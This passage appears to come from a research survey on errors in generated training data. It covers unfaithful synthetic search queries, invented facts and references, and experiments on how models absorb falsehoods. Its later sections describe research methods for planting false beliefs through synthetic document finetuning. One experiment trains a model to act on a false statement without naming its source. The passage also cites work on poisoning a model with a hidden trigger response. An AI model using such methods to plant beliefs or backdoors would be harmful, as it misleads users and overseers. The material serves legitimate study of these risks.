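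If the same error rates hold for all 927 queries, about 207 of the 345 flagged queries (60%) are unfaithful, as are about 10 of the 582 that the judges passed (1 in 60). The total would be roughly 217 queries, or 23% of the set, compared with the 37% that were flagged. The choice of judge affects the flagged share about as much. Claude alone flagged 23% of the queries and GPT-5.5 flagged 42%. Claude agreed with the researcher more often, in 91 of the 100 cases.

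The 83% somewhat overstates the agreement. In a first pass, without seeing the judges' labels, the researcher agreed with them on only 72 cases. The researcher then reviewed the 16 labels that all three judges had disagreed with and changed 11 of them. Because this review covered only disagreements, it could only raise the agreement. The researcher's labels are also just one person's opinion.

The judges followed a lenient rule that required them to accept "low mileage" for a limit of 40,000 miles and "Japanese car" for a Honda. Nobody can recover the exact limit or the make from those words, which helps explain how a query could be judged faithful even though all 30 parsers failed on it.

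### Why 37% is not the error rate of the corpus

The judges looked only at queries that every parser had missed. Unfaithful queries are much more likely than faithful ones to be in that group, so the group's error rate should be higher than the corpus's. If the other 8,073 queries were all faithful, the error rate for all 9,000 queries would be 3.8% by the judges' labels and about 2.4% after the correction above.

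The true rate is probably higher, because a parser can learn to fill in details that generators regularly leave out. A parser that has learned to supply a missing sort order, for example, would return the full request from an incomplete query, and the query would never reach the judges.

Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, show how much the choice of sample can affect the measured error rate. Their system generates questions about a telecom company's customer table and SQL database queries that should answer them. In a sample drawn mainly from pairs that an automatic judge had flagged, people found 42 of 234 SQL queries (18%) unfaithful to their question. From a random sample of 200, the team estimated that about 9% of queries in the whole dataset were unfaithful.

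The car audit can't be used to rank the generators either. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most queries flagged as unfaithful, 124 of the 415 that every parser missed, while Tencent's Hunyuan had the highest share, 63 of 101. Alibaba's Qwen3 had none in 78. But each generator worked from its own set of requests, and some sets may have been harder. If a generator words faithful queries unusually, the parsers will also miss more of them, which lowers its unfaithful share. The judges come from the same three families as the commercial generators, and one judge is the Gemini model that wrote some of the queries.

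### Rates from other audits

Audits that cover all the generated text, or a sample not chosen for failure, generally find lower rates. For *COAL-SQL*, Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions from SQL queries, which is close to writing a search query from a list of filters. A model then rejected 15% of the questions as unfaithful. It checked for the same defects, such as omitted conditions and reversed sort orders, among other faults. No person checked the 15% figure, and the car study suggests that a model's count can be well above a person's.

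In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), a language model played a user who reveals a task over several messages, and people found far fewer errors in those messages. Of the 2,317 that had to convey part of the task, 33 (1.4%) failed to do so. A message usually has less to convey than a car query with six constraints. If a generator independently had a 1.4% chance of losing each of six constraints, about 8% of its queries would lack at least one.

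In *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025), two people rated each of 150 questions that a model had written from formal database queries. No question was judged seriously faulty by both raters, but the developers had already excluded questions that failed an automatic test.

In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), simulated users ask for information from hospital records, and omissions are again the most common mistake. Omitted conditions accounted for 42% of the user mistakes that forced the researchers to repeat a conversation. This figure doesn't measure how often simulated users make mistakes, but it suggests that dropping constraints isn't limited to cars.

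### From a search form to open-ended search

A checker can compare a car query with its request because the request is a short list, but open-ended search has no such list. In the Qwen3 recipe, for example, the generator is given a passage and the content of the query is left open, so a checker can only test whether the passage answers the query.

People disagree about what a query means even when they have to express it in 47 fixed fields. When two people independently translated the same freely written car query into filter settings, their settings differed for 132 of 176 queries, mostly because they chose different filters. People would probably disagree more about a query such as "is my landlord allowed to do this", and an auditor would have trouble deciding what counts as a dropped constraint.

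According to *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), when a model writes queries for scientific papers without human examples, the queries contain more constraints than people's and are too specific. If models do the same in other kinds of search, added details may be a bigger problem in open-ended search than in car search, where the request limits what belongs in the query.

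A faithful query can also be unrealistic. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 322 questions collected from students at a Polish university with 1,851 that a Google tool had generated from the university's web pages. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. For 49% of the students' questions, no single page was enough to give an answer, whereas every generated question had a source page by design. An audit of the generated questions against those pages could find no errors and still miss these differences.

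The three defects would affect a retrieval model differently from a parser. Suppose the request has a maximum price of £8,000 and the positive document is an advert for a car at £7,500. If the query leaves out the limit, the advert still answers it, but so does a £9,000 car that was a correct hard negative for the original request, and that car becomes a wrong negative. If the query reverses the limit to "over £8,000", or adds a town 200 miles from the seller, the advert becomes a wrong positive. Ventirozos and colleagues trained only parsers, so these effects on retrieval remain untested.

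## False facts, numbers and sources in generated documents

The prompt for a document written from memory contains only a topic and some requirements, so auditors can't check the document against it as they can with a car query. They need other evidence to find false claims.

### Why the generator fills the gaps

A language model writes one token at a time and favours tokens that are likely to follow the text so far. Suppose a generator has to write a health page about the medicine Tarvexil but has never seen its leaflet. Such pages usually give a maximum dose, so after "adults should take no more than" the generator will write a number and a unit. Its training data included enough doses for it to produce a believable "80 mg", but it could get Tarvexil's dose right only by chance.

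Developers have to train a model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers give developers a reason to build models that attempt every question. Training data can also produce such models. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a corpus of text generated mostly from Wikipedia articles for training small language models. In 20% of its examples, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because the developers expected a model trained only on confident answers to answer everything. Their largest model declined to describe 67% of 600 subjects from outside the corpus. A comparable model trained on web text declined 7%, though its training data probably covered more of them.

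Document prompts such as Wang and colleagues' make it hard for a generator to decline. A tutorial isn't useful if, for example, it lists a button's location as unknown. The generator could keep the text vague, but other requirements in the prompt make that difficult.

### What each demand adds

| Demand in the prompt | Why it should lead to more false claims | Status of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | The generator has to continue after it has used up what it knows | Measured, for summaries from memory |
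| Citations | Each one needs an author, title, year and journal that belong together | Measured |
| Obscure topic | The training data contains less about it | Measured, for references |
| Low-resource language | The training data contains less text in it | Inferred |
| Expert tone | Experts give exact details, and hedging sounds out of place | Inferred |
| Statistics | An exact number is easier to get wrong than a rough description | Inferred |

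The best evidence on length comes from an experiment in the thesis *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). One model had trained on a collection of articles and stories, and another on a much larger set of generated texts about them. Both then summarised the originals from memory. When prompted for more detail, the first model added false claims and hardly any important true ones, while the second added mostly true claims. Longer texts therefore aren't necessarily less accurate, but a model that has learned little about the topic will fill the extra length with errors.

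*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

The evidence on languages is much weaker. In *HalluScore* (2026), three models gave factually wrong answers to more than 80% of a set of Arabic questions. But the researchers had chosen questions that tend to provoke errors, and they didn't ask the same ones in English. The models did best on straightforward factual questions and worst on confusing questions and those with a false premise, so the wording may matter as much as the language.

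The last two links in the table are plausible but supported only by reasoning. A generator that writes "in the nineteenth century" will be right more often than one that writes "in 1847", and a request for statistics or expert precision rules out the vaguer wording.

### Checking a text claim by claim

A long text can be mostly right, so a single verdict of true or false says little about it. Auditors usually work in three steps:

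1. A language model splits the text into short claims, each of which states one fact.
2. A second model compares each claim with a reference, such as a Wikipedia article, and labels it supported, contradicted or inconclusive.
3. The auditors report the share of supported claims.

The invented sentence "Tarvexil, first sold in 2011, should be taken twice a day with food, up to 80 mg in 24 hours" contains four claims. The leaflet supports "twice a day" and "with food", contradicts the 80 mg limit, and gives no year of first sale, so the 2011 claim is inconclusive.

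The score depends on what auditors do with the inconclusive claim. With S, C and I for the numbers of supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims, *It's All Training* uses two formulas:

precision = S / (S + C)

macro score = S / (S + C + I), averaged over all subjects

The sentence about Tarvexil gets 67% by the first formula and 50% by the second. The difference was much larger for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which scored 77.4% by the first and 29.5% by the second on the same texts, because nearly two thirds of its claims were inconclusive. Researchers also use the labels differently. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts both unsupported and contradicted claims as hallucinations, but has a separate label for claims that nobody can verify.

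Each step can go wrong:

- **Splitting.** Two researchers checked 410 extracted claims for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). One claim misstated the original text, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding sentences. In *It's All Training*, about 6% of the claims weren't about the subject at all, such as "the speaker is afraid", which came from a polite refusal.
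- **The reference.** It may leave out true facts or contain mistakes of its own.
- **The comparison.** The checking model may misread the claim or the reference.
- **The count.** A wrong dose and a wrong year of first sale have the same weight, although only the dose could hurt a patient.

Gaps in the reference probably matter most, since they can affect more than half of the claims.

### Measured rates in long texts

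*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measured Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B, three older models with about 7 billion parameters each. The models wrote five texts about each subject, and a checking model compared every claim with one reference document. *It's All Training* tested small models with a single question, asking what they knew about each of 500 subjects with Wikipedia articles.

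| Texts | Model | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | The three 7B models | 932 people | 26–32% of claims supported |
| Plots of books and films | The three 7B models | 301 titles | 14–47% supported |
| Medical terms | The three 7B models | 100 terms | 33–44% supported |
| Descriptions of Wikipedia subjects | Qwen3-0.6B | 500 subjects | 31% supported, 16% contradicted, 53% inconclusive |
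| Descriptions of Wikipedia subjects | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 500 subjects | 27% supported, 8% contradicted, 65% inconclusive |
| Descriptions of Wikipedia subjects | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 500 subjects | 37% supported, 8% contradicted, 56% inconclusive |

The first three rows don't show that some 70% of the claims in the biographies are false, because they have no separate category for claims that the reference doesn't mention. Phi-4-mini had a similar share of supported claims, but the reference contradicted only 8% of its claims. Another 65% were inconclusive. Some of those must be false too, but nobody knows how many, so Phi-4-mini's true error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 73%.

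The best current models probably do much better than the three 7B models in the table, but Shen and Macdonald's generator, though newer, is close to those three in size, with 8 billion parameters.

Short answers contain fewer errors. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) split 31,608 answers from language-model agents into 85,022 claims and found 5,540 of them false (6.5%) and 2,189 unverifiable (2.6%). The answers averaged fewer than three claims each, so this rate may not hold for a 500-word document. The rate may also be higher than for ordinary questions, because many of the questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common misconceptions.

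### Invented references

A reference is easier to check than most claims, because large databases list nearly all published research. In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 24% of GPT-4's real references contained a substantive error, such as a wrong volume or page number. About 62% of GPT-4's references were therefore real and free of such errors.

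Naser repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 2026. Ten models produced 69,557 references on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and a program looked for each one in three databases. These are some of the results:

| Model | References | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% |
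| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, so newer models aren't always better. The two GPT-5 models gave far fewer references than the others, so part of their advantage may come from leaving out doubtful ones. None of the ten models was its developer's most capable at the end of 2026.

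The true rates are probably somewhat lower than these. Naser counted a reference as real only if it closely matched a database entry. In a check by another language model with web search, 71 of 75 weaker matches were genuine, as were 8 of 75 references that the program had classified as invented.

All ten models invented more references when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for foundational work. Naser gives the rates as 74.1% and 55.0%. Both are higher than the table's overall rate of about 42%, so they can't use the same base as the table, and the direction of the difference is more reliable than the rates themselves.

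When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, the models produced none in 3,030 responses. Not asking for sources may therefore help developers avoid the problem, but it may not be enough. Springer and colleagues' smaller generator cited "Kvam et al., 2016" in a hard negative, although the recipe's settings don't include a request for references. Models that can leave out sources when answering questions may still add them when imitating articles about research, because such articles usually have them.

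*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with wrong details, as in the Kvam example. It also cites an analysis of 100 faulty references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Of those references, 66 were completely made up, and all 100 had several wrong details.

People often miss these errors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites an audit that found invented references in 295 of 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Expert reviewers let these references through, so a quick look at a few training examples is unlikely to catch them.

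### Claims that the source doesn't contain

Giving the generator a source reduces the need to invent, but a prompt that asks for far more text than the source contains can bring the problem back. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case, EntiGraph, a method for teaching a language model the contents of a small collection of documents. The generator first lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and ideas, and then discusses how particular entities relate to each other, with the document in the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo produced 455 million tokens from 265 articles and stories totalling 1.3 million tokens, a 350-fold increase.

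When a generator is prompted to relate two entities that the source document never connects, such as a character's sister and a lighthouse, it may make up a connection. *It's All Training* criticises EntiGraph because the method can introduce claims that are missing from the source, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

*Continually self-improving AI* reports a check of 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph corpus. The researchers judged 53% of them to be subjective, such as interpretations of a character's motives. The source supported 94.4% of the other 70 or so (95% confidence interval: 88.9% to 98.6%), which leaves about four unsupported sentences.

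Even this low error rate would produce many unsupported claims in a large corpus. If the average sentence has 25 tokens, the corpus contains about 18 million sentences. Roughly 8.5 million of them would make factual claims, and nearly half a million of those would be unsupported, with a confidence interval of about 120,000 to 950,000.

The rate also leaves out more than half of the text. An interpretation can be unsupported too, for example if it explains a quarrel that never takes place in the story. The researchers also judged the output of their own method. In the earlier paper, Yang and colleagues had fact-checked part of the generated text for a few books and found no errors. At an error rate of 5.6%, a check of 20 factual sentences would find no errors about a third of the time, so their result isn't surprising.

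Yang and colleagues expect more invented content when the sources are harder, such as research papers, so the result can't be assumed to hold for a generator that expands medical or legal documents.

### How often current models guess

For the newest models, the most useful public figures come from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge. It asks difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and business, and allows a model to decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

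incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

| Model and setting | Hallucination rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
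| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% | October 2026 |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the second from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

Claude Opus 5.5 can have a rate of 50% without getting half of its answers wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rewards correct answers and penalises incorrect ones. If this score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, then Opus 5.5, which scored 48, answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly, while Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 54, answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers, but it guessed much more often when it lacked the answer.

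Even the 17% is an error rate for test questions, not for documents. The questions are hard by design, and Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test in October to remove those that had become too easy. A generator writing a document can choose which facts to include, and many of them will be easy. But it can't decline as freely as it can in a test, so a low rate such as Gemini 4 Argon's may not carry over to documents either.

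A model's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement first gave GPT-6 Astra's rate as 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours; the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. Artificial Analysis and OpenAI both found a large improvement, but Artificial Analysis's rate for GPT-6 Astra is about 25 times OpenAI's revised rate.

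### From single claims to whole documents

Even a small error rate per claim can leave most documents with at least one false claim. Suppose a document contains 20 claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so 64% of such documents would contain at least one false claim. The share would be 23% with 5 claims and 87% with 40. Longer documents are therefore more likely to contain an error, even if each claim is just as accurate as in a shorter one.

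Real errors aren't independent. A single confusion, such as the one between the two Lake Eufaulas, can produce several false claims. Keeping the average at 5% of claims, or one per document, dependence changes the result as follows:

| How the errors occur | Documents with at least one false claim |
|---|---|
| Independently | 64% |
| At 1% for familiar topics and 9% for obscure ones, with half the documents on each | 52% |
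| In five groups of four claims that are all true or all false together | 23% |
| With all 20 claims true or false together | 5% |

The total number of false claims is the same in every row. When errors cluster, fewer documents contain any, but the affected ones contain more. Clustering is more likely than an unusually even spread, because a generator that doesn't know a topic will probably get several facts about it wrong. At an error rate of 5%, clustering would put the true share of documents with a false claim below 64%. If errors were spread more evenly than chance, the share could in theory reach 100%, with exactly one error in every document.

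### No count for retrieval training sets

None of the retrieval projects discussed so far has published a count of false claims in its generated documents. These projects include Wang and colleagues' 500,000 examples, the open version by Springer and colleagues, KaLM-Embedding, ReasonIR and GEM. The count for EntiGraph comes closest, but that corpus trains language models to recall facts, and each of its texts can be checked against a source document.

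Auditors of an invented document would have to find the evidence themselves. In a generated legal brief, they could look up the statutes, but they couldn't check claims about the fictional parties and their faulty product, because no reference covers them.

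## Experiments on what language models learn from false documents

Experiments with planted falsehoods can show what a model learns from false claims, which a count of those claims doesn't show. Most of these experiments use chatbots and other models that write text.

### Planting one false fact

The most thorough experiments use synthetic document finetuning, which means training a language model further on many generated documents that all treat a chosen statement as true. AI safety researchers use it to give models false beliefs on purpose, for example to test whether an auditor can find those beliefs. Here, a model "believes" a statement if its answers and actions fit the statement.

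Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false statements, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes should bake at 450 °F (232 °C) instead of the usual 350 °F (177 °C). The method has five steps:

1. The researchers describe a world in which the statement is true, in several paragraphs with background and supporting reasons.
2. A generator lists types of document, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. It then thinks of ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them.
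3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a short marker before each generated document and leave the marker out of the loss. Without these measures, the model tends to bring up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions.
4. They train the model to predict the next token in these texts, as in its original training.
5. They question the model directly, indirectly and under challenge.

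The documents average about 500 tokens, so each false fact takes about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost roughly $80 per fact.

A direct question might be about the right oven temperature for a cake. Indirect tests don't mention the planted fact. The model might have to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To challenge the model, the researchers told it that its recent training contained something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the planted fact over four turns. Another language model judged which version of the facts each answer matched, and the researchers discarded unclear answers.

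### Which facts took hold

| Kind of statement | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, but the untrained model often gave matching answers too |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold and mostly survived challenges |
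| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Took hold and mostly survived challenges |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Took hold in some tests, but often failed under scrutiny |

The planted facts affected work that had little in common with the training documents. The researchers trained one model on the false claim that traders unconsciously set prices according to the Fibonacci sequence. When they asked it to improve a trading algorithm, it built the idea into the design and cited 2018 research by a "Dr. Elena Marconi", who exists only in the planted story.

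Slocum and colleagues had a finetuned Qwen3-32B reason for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens, and told it to look for contradictions, but this didn't help it reject the false claims it was trained on. In one answer, the model mentioned that 350 °F is the common advice for cakes but still chose 450 °F. The model trained on a false law of gravity was less consistent. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

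The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate planted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A probe can succeed even if the model believes the falsehoods, because the generated documents differ from ordinary text in other ways, such as how often they use words for surprise.

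False statements were more likely to take hold if they were plausible to begin with. In most tests, the probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training on the false documents explained about 60% of the variation. This is a problem for synthetic data, because a generator is more likely to get an obscure detail wrong than a well-known fact such as the law of gravity. A wrong dose for a little-known medicine, for example, would contradict almost nothing the trained model had already learned.

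### A warning label barely helps

Slocum and colleagues had the original Llama model rate samples of the synthetic documents, and it rated those on most topics as highly artificial. Training the model on the same documents still changed its beliefs.

The researchers then added a notice at the top of every document describing the text as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. Both notices weakened the model's belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. When asked, the model could tell from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy, so it either didn't use this ability during training or used it without effect.

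One change that did work was training the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. Without the instruction, the model no longer treated them as true. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same kind of instruction worked less well at the top of a document.

In this experiment, labels like "fictional example" did little to stop a model from learning false claims as facts. This matters for generated training documents about imaginary companies and people, which a developer might label in the same way. But every document in the experiment repeated the same claim, and a label might work better on a story that appears only once.

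Other signs of unreliability, such as invented institutions in place of well-known ones or no affiliations at all, also made almost no difference. The model learned more when the documents agreed with each other and stated the false fact clearly.

### How well the beliefs survived push-back

Slocum and colleagues compared finetuning with two methods that need less computation. One put the false statement in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, and the other edited the parameters that link a subject to a fact. Models with edited parameters performed poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false facts in their work but often abandoned them in the four-turn debate. Finetuned models usually kept them, except for some of the obvious falsehoods, and often defended them with details from the planted story.

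In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get similar results without a separate training run for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They wanted the model to believe any new statement placed in that tag. For comparison, they trained 25 single-fact models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact.

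In their push-back test, the user first asks the model what it knows about the false statement and whether the statement is accurate. The user then objects that reliable sources contradict the answer. Finally, the user claims to have checked authoritative references and demands a correction. The belief counts as surviving only if the model asserts the false statement throughout.

| Qwen3-8B model | False statement survived both objections |
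|---|---|
| Original model, statement in the prompt | 0.6% |
| Trained to believe statements in the tag | 47% |
| The same, with further training not to mention the tag | 55% |
| Single-fact models | More often than in any other row, plotted without an exact figure |

Each of the first three rows comes from 320 conversations about 80 facts. The single-fact results come from a different set of 25 facts, so the comparison is approximate. The 55% is also hard to interpret, because the further training rewarded the model for acting on a false statement without naming the tag as its source. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may have taught the model to hide the source without believing the statement more.

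The single-fact models also became worse at recognising invented things unrelated to their training. The researchers asked whether various things were real or fictional, including 24 made-up names such as the mineral "orrenite". For these names, the average probability of answering "real" was 0.8% in the original model and 34% in the single-fact models. For real things, the average stayed at about 95%. False documents may therefore do harm beyond the claims they contain. However, the researchers report no models trained as heavily on one true fact, so the cause could be the narrow training rather than the falsehood.

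### When truer training data makes a model less truthful

Training a language model only on true documents can still lead to false answers if the model doesn't already know what the documents contain.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of unfamiliar facts in the questions and answers used to train a model. The model learned these facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions.

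One explanation is that training examples teach a habit as well as facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research which found that models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar examples in their training data. A model that has never come across Tarvexil and trains on the correct limit of 40 mg may learn the limit, but it may also learn to give an exact dose for medicines it knows nothing about.

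*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* extends this work to longer texts. Its researchers compared human-written texts, mainly from Wikipedia, with texts that the models had written about the same subjects. They split each text into claims, kept some of them and merged these into a new training text. They chose the claims in different ways:

- A reference check kept generated claims that the human-written text supported.
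- A probe kept claims that it classified as true from the model's own internal activations. The researchers treat this as a measure of what the model believes.
- A random filter kept generated claims regardless of whether they were true.

Each example had the same number of claims under every method. After training, Mistral-7B wrote about new subjects, and the table shows the share of its claims that a reference supported.

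| Training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30% | 14% | 35% |
| Human-written | 55% | 34% | 57% |
| Human-written, probe | 67% | 65% | 64% |
| Generated, random filter | 53% | 52% | 41% |
| Generated, reference check | 70% | 68% | 61% |
| Generated, probe | 77% | 71% | 69% |

The researchers tested three models on three domains. In six of the nine combinations, training on randomly filtered generated text produced a more accurate model than training on human-written text, even though most claims in the generated text were probably unsupported. Training on human-written text made some models less accurate. Llama-2's accuracy on plots, for example, fell from 47% to 26%.

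The probe's effect on human-written text is the best evidence that familiarity matters, because the researchers treated every claim in that text as true. Keeping only the claims the probe accepted raised accuracy by 6 to 30 points in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, the probe rejected every claim. On generated text, the probe did at least as well as the reference check in all nine combinations, although it let more false claims into the training data. The researchers scored the final models with the same kind of reference check, which should have favoured the reference-checked data.

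The models seem to have learned which claims to make, in addition to any particular facts. After training on its own probe-filtered biographies, Mistral's accuracy on plots rose from 14% to 60%. Biographies contain few plots, so new knowledge can't explain much of this gain. The model also didn't simply write less, since its answers about plots still averaged ten claims and it declined only 2.5% of requests.

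In other cases, accuracy rose but the model gave less information. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and it declined 29% of requests. The probe also tended to favor less detailed claims, which are easier to get right.

Each model trained on text it had written itself, so most of the errors were ones it would have made anyway. The results therefore don't mean that false training data is harmless. A small model trained on text from a much larger one gets both facts and errors that are new to it. Its developers may also have to teach it when to decline to answer, as SYNTH's developers did with their refusals.

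### Scattered errors and repeated errors

In synthetic document finetuning, thousands of documents repeat one falsehood and agree on the details. Accidental errors in ordinary synthetic data vary more. One page might put Tarvexil's limit at 80 mg, another at 60 mg and a third at 100 mg.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this difference on small models trained from scratch. The training data contained each maths problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In the other, they all followed one false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov measured how much probability the trained model gave to the correct solution:

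share = P(correct) / ( P(correct) + Σ P(false) ), where the sum runs over every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced.

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. It is important to add up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions, because if half the probability goes to the right answer and the rest is split among ten wrong ones, the right answer is much more likely than each of them, even though the model doesn't favour the truth.

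| Errors in the training data | Share for the correct solution | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 35.5% |

These figures are for a model with 86 million parameters, which favoured the truth slightly over random errors but not over a consistent false rule. Smaller models showed no preference on this data even when the errors were random, but they still solved more new problems after training on random errors than on consistent ones. A model normally gives its most likely answer, so it can choose the correct answer over random errors because the probability of an error is split among many different wrong answers.

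The effect persisted when random errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four such errors for each correct solution, the correct one had a share of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. With consistent errors, however, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when errors made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%.

In another test, the wrong answer varied systematically, with a digit in the problem determining which one appeared. The correct solution's share then fell below 50% in models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, although in the cases Krestnikov reports, the models still gave it a higher probability than the particular wrong answer in the data. A generator that writes questions about children's doses whenever the persona is a paediatric nurse makes this kind of predictable mistake.

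Models also failed to favor the truth over consistent errors in ordinary text. Krestnikov replaced names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan", for example, and trained models on an equal mix of original and altered text. The models preferred the original in only 46–49% of pairs. In one exception, models did show some preference for the truth over a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem. Krestnikov has no confirmed explanation for this.

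All these models are tiny by current standards, and most of the evidence comes from maths. In the main tests, every error also had a correct counterpart, whereas synthetic data about an obscure medicine may contain several wrong doses and no right one. A model couldn't learn the correct dose from that data, but it could still learn to answer with an exact number.

### How much repetition it takes

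Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, but obvious falsehoods needed more. Training repeatedly on fewer documents also produced belief in the plausible facts.

An accidental error is unlikely to reach this number in a varied dataset. In a set of 500,000 examples, such as the one Wang and colleagues made with GPT-4, the same falsehood would have to appear in 0.4% to 2% of them. Their set has about three examples per task, so most errors tied to one task would appear only a few times.

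The risk is greater when a developer generates a lot of text from a few sources. The EntiGraph corpus, for example, averages about 1.7 million tokens per source. That amount is within the range in which false beliefs appeared, although only part of the text would concern any one fact. If the generator misread a source in the same way each time, the mistake could appear often enough for a model trained on the text to learn it.

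Varying the documents doesn't protect against an error they all repeat, and may make it worse. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and found that making them more varied had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions, but led it to use the false fact much more in indirect tests. Developers vary their prompts so that the model will apply what it learns widely, and it may apply a shared mistake widely too.

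Mixing in accurate text may help less than its volume suggests. When Slocum and colleagues added an equal share of web pages, the model became less likely to mention the planted fact unprompted, but its belief didn't weaken much. The pages were on other subjects, so they rarely contradicted the fact. Krestnikov also cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of malicious documents needed to corrupt a model stayed almost constant as models and their training data grew. However, that study planted a hidden response to a trigger phrase, and a factual belief may behave differently.

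### Which errors one generator will repeat

A generator that has no idea what the answer is tends to guess differently each time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that was asked three times for one person's birthday and answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Exact numbers, dates and references on obscure subjects are therefore likely to vary from one output to the next.

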